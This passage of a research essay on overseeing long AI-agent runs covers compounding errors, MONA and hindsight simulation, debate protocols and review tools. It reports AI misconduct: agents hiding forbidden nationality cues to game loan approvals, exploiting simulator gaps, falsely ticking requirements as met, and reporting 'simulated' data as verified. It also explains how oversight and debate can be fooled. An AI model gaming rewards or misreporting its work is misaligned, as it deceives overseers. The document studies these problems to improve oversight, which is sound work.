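A rater who adds up the risks of each step would consider any 100-step plan with a 1% risk per step certain to fail, and the agent would learn from her to avoid long plans. If some raters average the risks and others add them, a reward model that learns from all of them may come closer to the truth than either group, so the most harmful biases are those that most raters share.

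All of this follows from assumed biases. Nobody seems to have measured how much people neglect compounding and then trained an agent on those same people's ratings. Heath lists correlated overseer errors among the things still to be tested, so even the reassuring result for MONA covers only random noise and a few simple distortions.

Occasional accurate ratings might help. When Egashira and colleagues used a faultless checker in one of every ten training steps, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. They had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse. A developer could follow up some finished migrations for several months and train on those results too, but that might not be enough if raters strongly favoured harmful plans.

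### When simulated outcomes are safe

Hindsight simulation should reduce the neglect of compounding, because the simulation, rather than the overseer, calculates how errors compound. With MONA, the overseer still makes the forecast, which may be biased. This difference favours hindsight simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues found a way for simulated consequences to reintroduce reward hacking.

Another version of the loan experiment changed the source of the approval. After the agent wrote a summary, a second, fixed model decided on the loan, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent again quickly learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the second model responded to it. Optimising one step at a time didn't prevent this, because the approval for that step already included the reward from the next one.

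The score in Liang and colleagues' shop measured what the customer wanted, but the data in the loan task rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers had forbidden. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would therefore have rewarded it. Showing a rater the consequences helps only if those consequences include whatever she would object to. She could see a misdirected parcel in a simulation of the migration, but perhaps not that the agent had copied customers' data somewhere it didn't belong.

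The two tasks also differ in how the agent's output affects the simulated result. The shop's world model did not take the conversation as input, so the chatbot could exploit the model's errors only through the customer's choice. A simulator of the migration would have to run the agent's scripts, so an agent could learn to do well by exploiting what the simulator leaves out. For example, if no two simulated customers shared an email address, the duplicate rule would do no damage in the simulation, and training would favour it.

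Simulated outcomes are safest when the agent influences a single decision, the simulator's errors don't depend on what the agent does, and the rater sees every consequence that matters. The consultancy tasks nearly met these conditions, except that buyers never saw some of the products. A long agent run may violate all three.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by safety. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself. The second is an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. The third is a better forecaster whom the overseer consults, such as a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward. The last three are the outcome when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator,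 the outcome when the agent finishes it there, and the real outcome, which is what ordinary training uses.

The MONA paper describes flattering or misleading a user, the problem that Liang and colleagues address, as a single-step hack. For future systems that are much more capable than people, it favors combining foresight with other remedies for such hacks. It doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, because the method gives up some performance and developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. So hindsight seems the better choice today for tasks that someone can simulate well, but it becomes riskier as agents get better at finding the simulator's gaps.

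A developer can also correct some of the overseer's bias without showing her the outcome. Under MONA, her approval can't depend on the observed consequences of the agent's own action, but she could use error rates from earlier migrations to calculate that a 60-step plan has a 55% chance of success, and give her approval accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues would even allow her to commission a research project before she decides.

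They also advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps make it easier to see what an action does, but they don't shorten the future the overseer has to forecast. At step 12 she may understand every line of the duplicate rule and still have to predict 48 more steps and several months of parcels.

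## Breaking a long judgement into short ones

Designers of scalable oversight try to spare the overseer such long forecasts by giving her smaller questions that she can answer. Their two best-known methods are amplification and debate, and errors compound at a different point in each.

### Splitting the question

In amplification, a person who can't answer a question splits it into subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the system to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) intended the method for tasks that an expert can split up but can't solve. On their test tasks, a model trained this way learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice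 the computation per question.

The head of IT might split "Will this plan leave us with a working database?" into questions about the list of tables, the scripts, the backup and the website switchover. She might then keep splitting the question about the scripts until she reaches one she can answer without knowing anything about databases, such as whether two customers can share an email address.

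But she still needs all the answers to be right, so errors compound in the oversight too. If a conclusion needs 50 subanswers that are each 99% reliable and independent of one another, all of them are right 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the time. An overseer who averaged the reliabilities instead of multiplying them would feel 99% sure. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she needs each subanswer to be wrong only about once in 975 times. If each of the 50 rests on 50 more, the answers at the bottom can be wrong only about once in 49,000 times.

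Ought (2020), a research organisation, asked each participant to judge a single step of a short argument about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Judgements of the main claim alone were no better than chance, but combined verdicts on the steps of arguments one or two levels deep did better.

Longer arguments would be harder to judge, because the evaluators' mistakes compound too. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument, they will reject a sound 60-step argument 45% of the time.

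### Disputing a single step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, where one system's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises only the point most likely to win, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather.

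When a process has many steps, the debaters can find the disputed one by repeatedly halving the process. Suppose Alice says that the 60-step migration will end with every customer's address correct. She also describes the database as it will be after step 30, and Bob says whether her mistake comes before or after that point. If he chooses the first half, she describes the database after step 15, and so on. Sixty steps take six rounds, and a million take twenty. Eventually they disagree about one step, say step 12, and the judge only has to decide whether five buyers at a small firm might share an office email address. The judge doesn't need to know how often agents err or multiply error rates across steps.

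In theory, a judge needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s elementary operations can settle a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bob has to know where the error is. If he picks the half containing the error 90% of the time in each round, he reaches the faulty step after six rounds in 53% of debates, compared with one in 64 if he has to guess.

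An agent that acts in the world can't choose its later actions until it sees the results of earlier ones, so Irving and colleagues would hold one debate per action. The migration would then need 60 debates. If each debate reaches the right verdict 99% of the time, all 60 do so in 55% of migrations. That is also how often the agent would make no mistakes if it got each step right 99% of the time.

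Halving also fails when the steps involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of every random step so that each looks plausible while the whole is extremely improbable. An agent that promises a flawless 600-step job makes this kind of claim. Bob has no step to dispute, because success is the most likely outcome at each one. Yet if each step has a 1% chance of error and errors aren't repaired, only 0.2% of such jobs go as promised. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a debate for such cases.

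The debaters could argue about probabilities instead. If Alice gives the 60-step migration a 95% chance of succeeding, Bob can ask how much of the risk lies in each half. By the last round she has to claim that a typical step fails about once in 1,170 times, while Bob might say once in a hundred. The judge then has to tell a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one, which is hard when looking at a single step.

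### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault and there are too many steps to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

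Their simplest example is a very large number that a quick test has shown not to be prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that is far harder than knowing that one exists.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat a real debate. The physics arguments worried them more, because honest arguments could look much the same. In one example, the honest side already had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. The widest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

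A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. She picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If her answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. Her argument therefore almost certainly has a false premise, but she doesn't know which one it is.

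The head of IT faces something similar when every step of a plan looks sound. At an error rate of 1% per step, a sixty-step plan has a 45% chance of containing an error, but she has no particular reason to object to any one step. A critic who tells her that something in the plan is probably wrong could say the same about a good plan. She could refuse all long plans, but that would include the ones that would have worked.

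She is better off than the physics judge in one way, because she can have the agent rehearse the migration on a copy of the database, where somebody could find the wrong merges in the records. But she is worse off in another, because the honest physics debater knew that the conclusion was false, and she has at most an error rate to go on.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided this problem by dropping the halving. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the other picks out a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge always answers the same question the same way, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, and an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the original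 task.

The method assumes that the debaters can predict what a person would say about any step, and that the complete argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in terms an AI system can judge may become impossibly long when every step has to make sense to a person. A sixty-line migration plan is easy to write out, but a full explanation of why each line will work with this retailer's billing software might be too long.

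People also disagree about individual steps, so the method needs a version that allows for different judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step excludes studies with clear flaws, and a debater might predict that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent objects, raters vote, and the first debater wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

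This version requires that small changes in judgement have limited effects on the conclusion. If no single judgement's probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K². When every step of a chain must be right, K can be about as large as the number of steps. For the 60-step migration, K² would then be about 3,600, far more than the number of steps. With the proof's constants, the method needs some 20 million samples even when K is 1, so the theorem is useful for showing how that number grows but not as a practical procedure. An overseer gets the promised reduction in work only on tasks where errors compound weakly.

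### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits a long judgement into short ones, but the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until the last round, when a human judgement decides the outcome. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

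Suppose one of 50 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion by saying that exactly one is false and giving each a 2% chance of being false. To earn much, Alice would have to pick a subclaim on which his estimate is far off. But whichever she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only two percentage points.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some small number ρ. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected this definition after several of its authors found an error in the main theorem.

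Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims only that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If her conclusion instead depends on all 50 subanswers being right, ρ is 50, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 50% doubt about the whole. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not their conclusions are true. Rejecting a sound plan is safer than accepting a bad one, but the retailer would lose some sound plans.

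Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showed that no protocol can avoid this problem if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. In their protocol, Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when at most half do, checking a random paper from her list exposes her at least a quarter of the time, and eleven such checks expose her about 96% of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob would have to check all 50.

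They proved that the number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ for an argument with d levels. For a plan whose 60 steps must all be right, the bound means that a checker must examine at least 48 steps to reach the correct verdict at least 90% of the time. The steps the critic examines count towards that total, so an AI critic could examine nearly all of them if it can predict what a person would say about each. This takes little work for 60 steps, but a few spot checks cannot establish that a long chain is sound, however well the debate is designed.

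By the same measure, a good check makes a plan much easier to oversee. Suppose the agent adds a check before step 59 that would repair any earlier error. An error in the first 58 steps then ruins the migration only if the check also fails. The deletions in steps 59 and 60 still have to go right on their own, so ρ drops from 60 to 3, and the overseer can concentrate on those two steps and on whether the check works. The plan's existing count of records would not be enough, because it does not detect wrong merges.

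### Recent experiments with judges

The latest experiments have tested debate on facts, puzzles and maths problems, and none of those described here gave judges a multi-step plan.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading arguments by copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In groups whose votes were weighted by confidence or similar measures, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

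Debate evidently corrected some mistaken beliefs. But a coin toss would have been right half the time, and the judges were deliberately drawn from people with both true and false starting beliefs. Their accuracy was also far below the 99% in the calculations above. Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though this could be due to chance.

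*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. The study paired five weaker AI judges with stronger debaters on code and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three of the pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The rate at which these judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

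A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the theory, the debaters need several rounds to narrow a long argument down to one step. Those rounds may have been unnecessary for these puzzles, because a critic could refute a program with one input on which it failed.

Debate can also protect training from a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Without a critic, a model trained to solve maths problems learned to exploit its weaker judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

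Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. Maths solutions have many steps, but the judge ruled only on the final answer. The researchers mention the trajectories of coding agents as a possible use but did not test it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which compares debate with a cooperative alternative, also uses reasoning questions.

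Most of the proofs treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so a judge's answers can vary but can't be systematically wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead has a person carry out a check in every round and allows for her making mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often she makes them and how often the check passes a false claim even when done correctly. If she makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, she has a 33% chance of making at least one in 20 rounds.

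### Totals and gaps between steps

Some risks don't lie in any single step that a debater could dispute. In the example of the cloud agent, each new credential was harmless, and the danger came from having thirteen live at once. A debate about each of the sixty actions could end correctly without anyone mentioning how many credentials were live.

A debate about the total number of live credentials would work well. Alice would state the total at the end of the week and how much each half of the week had added to it. Bob would dispute one half, and they would keep splitting the disputed part until the judge had only a single day's entries to check. Irving and colleagues expect this procedure to work perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation like addition, and are less sure about other cases. Someone would still have to think of asking about the total, even though the judge wouldn't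 have to think of keeping a running one.

Errors that come from interactions between steps are harder to expose. The migration plan, for example, loses every customer who opens an account between the copying and the switch. Barnes and Christiano met a similar problem in debates where each claim was true but together they gave a false impression. They let the debaters also dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. Bob could use that question to raise the missing customers, but to answer it the judge has to think about how the parts of the plan fit together, which splitting the judgement was meant to spare her.

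Debate might therefore catch most of an agent's errors but miss some. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. One of its four conditions is that the system works in a setting that tolerates some errors. The retailer's migration meets that condition until step 59, when the agent deletes the old database.

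## Tools that help a reviewer

Debate gives an overseer an easier question, while most reviewing tools help her answer the original one. They organize the record, flag suspicious steps, compare the agent's beliefs with the evidence, calculate risk, or try the plan in a copy of the environment. Researchers have tested tools that display and search the record much more than tools that would calculate how errors compound.

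### Displaying the run

The record of an agent's run is usually a long list of actions, summaries and screenshots. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to improve on this format in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web.

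In the first study, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and guessed it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that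 the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
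| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface reduced the time taken to find an error by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and raised accuracy by 0.18 and confidence in missed errors by 0.85. With so few participants, only the effect on confidence is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two more correct answers than they had with the ordinary display.

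The researchers wrote the specifications by hand and relied on the agent's own account to mark which requirements it had met. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a green tick, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the retailer's migration, a tick would appear next to "duplicate customers removed" if the agent reported removing them, even if duplicates remained.

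A display can also show the reviewer the combined effect of several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has allowed both the email tool and the recipient. Eighty volunteers each made 12 such decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

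| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

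Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display added no facts to those in the log, but it included a sentence explaining how they were connected, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants who saw it approved unsafe requests about eight percentage points less often than those who saw the log, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 20 points lower to 4 points higher.

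When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. These cases most resemble the duplicate rule at step 12, whose effects reach the website through scripts, batches and a switchover. A single sentence may not be able to explain a long chain, but thirty decisions are too few to show that the sentence is useless in such cases.

Participants always saw correct statements, whereas a working tool would have to find the connections itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which data went into each file, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked actions without asking anyone, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43% to 5%. Keeping bad actions away from people may be easier than helping people recognise them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026)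 cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them.

### Locating the mistake

A reviewer with ten minutes to check sixty steps would benefit from a tool that showed her where to look. The benchmark TRAVERSE, which Rahman and colleagues built from 1,423 agent runs, measures how well models can do this. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

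The annotators could agree and still be wrong, since both could overlook the same flaw. For the biology runs, at least, they also saw a language model's suggestions, which may have led them to the same answers. Still, people who read a whole run without time pressure seem able to agree on where most runs went wrong.

Six frontier models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best on failed software runs, where it found the exact step of the mistake 27% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the best on failed computer-use runs, at 32%, and it reached 63% on the much shorter biology runs. The models were often close, however. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the software runs, which might be good enough for a tool that only has to show a reviewer roughly where to look.

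The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all. Claude Opus 4.6 still missed about two thirds of the failed software runs, while GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them but also flagged about 55% of the successful ones. About half of the software runs in the benchmark had failed. If an agent failed only one time in ten and GPT-5.5 still flagged the same shares of failed and successful runs, about six out of seven of its warnings would be false alarms, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them.

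Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, with four billion parameters, to judge every step. Most steps in a run are right, so a model that calls every step correct can seem accurate. Averaging the share of good steps and the share of bad steps it recognised would give it a score of 50% without it finding any mistakes. They multiplied the two shares instead, so a model that called every step in a failed run correct scored zero for those judgments. Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models, including in runs from biology, a field it had not trained on.

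Scout can also choose the best of several attempts at a task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same attempts, success was 84.3% on the terminal tasks and 75.8% on the software tasks. But choosing well only requires comparing whole runs, so these gains do not show how well Scout would direct a person to step 12. The retailer also can't run its real migration several times and keep the best result.

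Another benchmark gives little more reason to rely on such tools. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 126 failed runs, and the best found the decisive step in 45% of them. These runs are easier to search than those in TRAVERSE because a typical one has only about ten steps.

A tool could instead offer a shortlist. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that puts the decisive step among its top three suggestions in 75% of the same kind of runs, and among its top five in 91%. The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because five steps are about half of a typical run in that collection. A shortlist of five would save far more reading on a sixty-step run, if it were as accurate.

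Tools have less information to use before a run ends. CatchBench also tests whether a model can tell, before a run, which of an agent's permissions the task does not need. On a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the best model got 0.70, while flagging every permission got 0.60. During software runs, the best method for predicting failure ranked a run that would fail above one that would succeed in 82% of comparisons, averaged over four points in the run. For customer-service tasks the figure was 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

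CatchBench also shows that test results can be a misleading guide to choosing such a tool. In one of its six sources of permission data, the permission that the task needed always came first in the list. A rule that looked only at the order got a perfect score there, although it would be useless to a reviewer.

### Evidence that nobody used

A reviewer may do better to look for contradictions than for mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked whether the records of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed. They found such evidence in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

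Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. An agent that detected it was stuck in a loop typically wrote a new plan that kept the false assumption behind the loop. Warning the agent is therefore not enough, and a reviewer who sees that it has "replanned" should check whether the new plan still relies on false assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of check could have reached each error:

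| Check | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits that the agents must accept at the start | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops runs which have stalled | 40% |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |

These figures are estimates of what might have worked. Claude, a language model, read the runs and judged which checks applied. No person repeated the annotation, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. In 59% of the runs that had human labels, Claude's choice of the original error was within one step of the human choice, although Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions.

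The sample also exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence, because it contains only failed runs. An agent that noticed a contradiction and corrected itself in time would probably have succeeded, and so would not be in the study. We don't know how many apparent contradictions a judge would find in successful runs, so a company can't tell how often such a judge would interrupt its reviewers with false alarms.

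Even so, a reviewer can assess a contradiction without special skill if a tool shows it to her. For example, the migration agent might print a few merged customer records while testing its scripts, and one record might contain two different surnames. The head of IT could see that something was wrong without understanding the script.

### Calculating the risk of a whole plan

None of these tools tells the reviewer how likely a plan is to succeed. A calculator could, and most of the mathematics is simple. It would need the agent's error rate, the chance that a later step detects and repairs an error, and the point at which repair becomes impossible. For the migration, it might produce a report like this hypothetical one:

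| Quantity | Report |
|---|---|
| Risk of the whole plan | 27% to 80% chance of no error, based on 6 errors in 600 earlier steps |
| Stock | 310 customers merged so far, none checked by a person |
| Growth | Faulty order histories double every 4 steps |
| Irreversible steps | 59 and 60; no earlier check can detect a wrong merge |

The wide range in the first row is unavoidable. Six errors in 600 steps suggest a 1% error rate, which gives a 55% chance that all sixty steps go right. But an agent with a true rate of 0.4% or 2.2% could also have made six errors. A calculator that printed only "55%" would hide this uncertainty, and since the students overvalued a spreadsheet, people might trust the number too much.

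The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Agents err far more often just after a mistake, so the calculator should use the error rate for steps that follow correct ones. It would also need separate rates for easy and hard steps. Alternatively, it could count successful runs instead of steps. If six of ten similar migrations succeeded, the next one's chance of success is plausibly between 26% and 88%. This estimate is no more precise, but it needs no assumption about how errors cluster within a run, and it already accounts for mistakes the agent repairs.

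Running totals are easier, because a program only has to add and subtract. Hossain and colleagues' monitor already updates a record of files, recipients and permissions after every event. It could also display the number of outstanding permissions, which would have revealed the cloud agent's thirteen live credentials. The designer still has to decide in advance which totals matter, and a reviewer who sees a total for credentials may not ask for a total of merged customers.

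Irreversible steps are hard to mark. Rahman and colleagues found that a search for suspicious keywords would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions in their runs. In 54% of cases, human labelers had marked the unsafe step as correct, since such a step can look reasonable on its own. To mark step 60 as irreversible, a tool has to establish that no other backup exists.

I know of no published experiment in which people reviewed agents' plans with a calculator of this kind. The closest evidence comes from the logarithmic scale in the whisky experiment and from the study of doubling times. In both, the experimenters supplied the correct rates. A test with agents' plans should also include some for which the calculator's rates are wrong, to see whether reviewers notice.

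### Rehearsing the plan

In a dry run, the agent carries out its plan on a copy of the system, and the reviewer inspects the result before anything real changes. The reviewer doesn't need to know any error rates to do this. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a version for single actions, in which an agent supports decisions in a simulated operation with casualties, landing zones and planned routes. Before an action takes effect, the system can apply it to a second copy of the simulated world, check the consequences and undo it, so a bad action can be stopped in time. The checks cover only the simulated world, so they will miss anything its designers left out.

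Rehearsing the migration on a full copy of the database would apply the duplicate rule to real customer records without affecting the live ones. A person could then find the damage, but only by looking through the merged records, because the agent's record count would pass in the rehearsal just as it would in the real run. The rehearsal would also miss customers who open an account between the copying and the switch, because nobody opens accounts in a copy. To expose that problem, the retailer would have to replay a day of real traffic during the rehearsal.

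An agent may also act differently in the real migration than in the rehearsal. If it writes new scripts, a successful rehearsal shows only that it can succeed. Even after 20 rehearsals without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Running the exact scripts from the rehearsal is safer because it leaves the agent fewer chances to make a new mistake.

Hindsight simulation uses the same idea in training. An agent that trains against a simulator thousands of times has much more opportunity to exploit the simulator's gaps than one that rehearses in it once.

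### Do AI assistants share the human biases?

A company might ask another language model whether the plan will work, but this would help little if the model misjudged accumulation and delay as people do. Researchers have tested models on some of the tasks used to study these errors in people.

In the beer game, older models behaved much like human players or worse. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and with all of them, orders varied more the closer they were to the factory. In a simpler ordering task, most of the models also ordered too close to average demand, which resembles human anchoring. Giving the models information about their partners reduced the swings in orders considerably. GPT-4o's swings almost disappeared, but mainly because it copied its partners' orders.

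Later models play the game better. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 100 students who had played it at Georgia Tech. Many older models had costs about ten times those of the student teams. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and the best set-up, which used the small reasoning model Qwen-3 4B, had costs up to 80% lower than the students'. That set-up also had tuned prompts, shared data and spending limits, so its result does not show how a model would perform unaided.

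The average is also an incomplete guide for anyone who has to approve a single run, because the agents' orders differed between runs even when customers ordered exactly the same amounts. These differences grew over time and towards the factory, a pattern Long and colleagues call the "agent bullwhip". Sampling several answers and combining them did not remove it, which suggests a weakness in the models' strategy and not just random noise.

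A fixed budget did help, because it kept an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order in response. A cap of ten live credentials would similarly have forced the cloud agent to stop on day 3 and revoke some, even if neither the agent nor its reviewer was keeping count.

Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, all now old, from four companies questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret evidence, larger and newer models were usually more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. On questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Telling a model to think like a rational investor helped a little.

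In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine experiments on business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's on the beer game, with language models in place of people. The models often reproduced the average human effect, but their answers weren't spread out the way people's were. Ten copies of a model are therefore a poor substitute for ten reviewers, whose different mistakes may partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which a company would be likely to use today.

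A current model can calculate 0.99⁶⁰. The experiments don't show whether it would think to do so when asked to review a plan, or whether it would notice that the error rate is a guess. They mostly test decisions and forecasts, and none tests how well a model judges another agent's long plan.

A tool can also pick up a bias from the people who rate its answers. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank plans for repairing harm an agent has already done. Their raters tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough or lasting ones. People later preferred the repairs chosen by this model to those of an ordinary agent, by a margin equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons.

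But when two raters judged the same pair of plans, they hardly agreed on which was better (kappa 0.15). They also judged written plans without seeing the outcomes, so the preference for quick repairs may be sensible or may come from neglecting later damage. In the migration, a tool with this preference might recommend a plan that corrects the hundred damaged records but leaves the duplicate rule in place for the next import.

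### What remains for the reviewer

Every tool relies on an assumption that someone has to check, and the duplicate rule could get past all of them:

| Tool | What it assumes | How it could miss the duplicate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specification with ticks | The agent describes its work correctly | The agent did remove the duplicates, as it understood them |
| Mistake finder | The faulty step was wrong on the evidence available at the time | At step 12, nothing had shown that customers share email addresses |
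| Search for contradictions | The record contains the evidence | The agent never printed two merged customers side by side |
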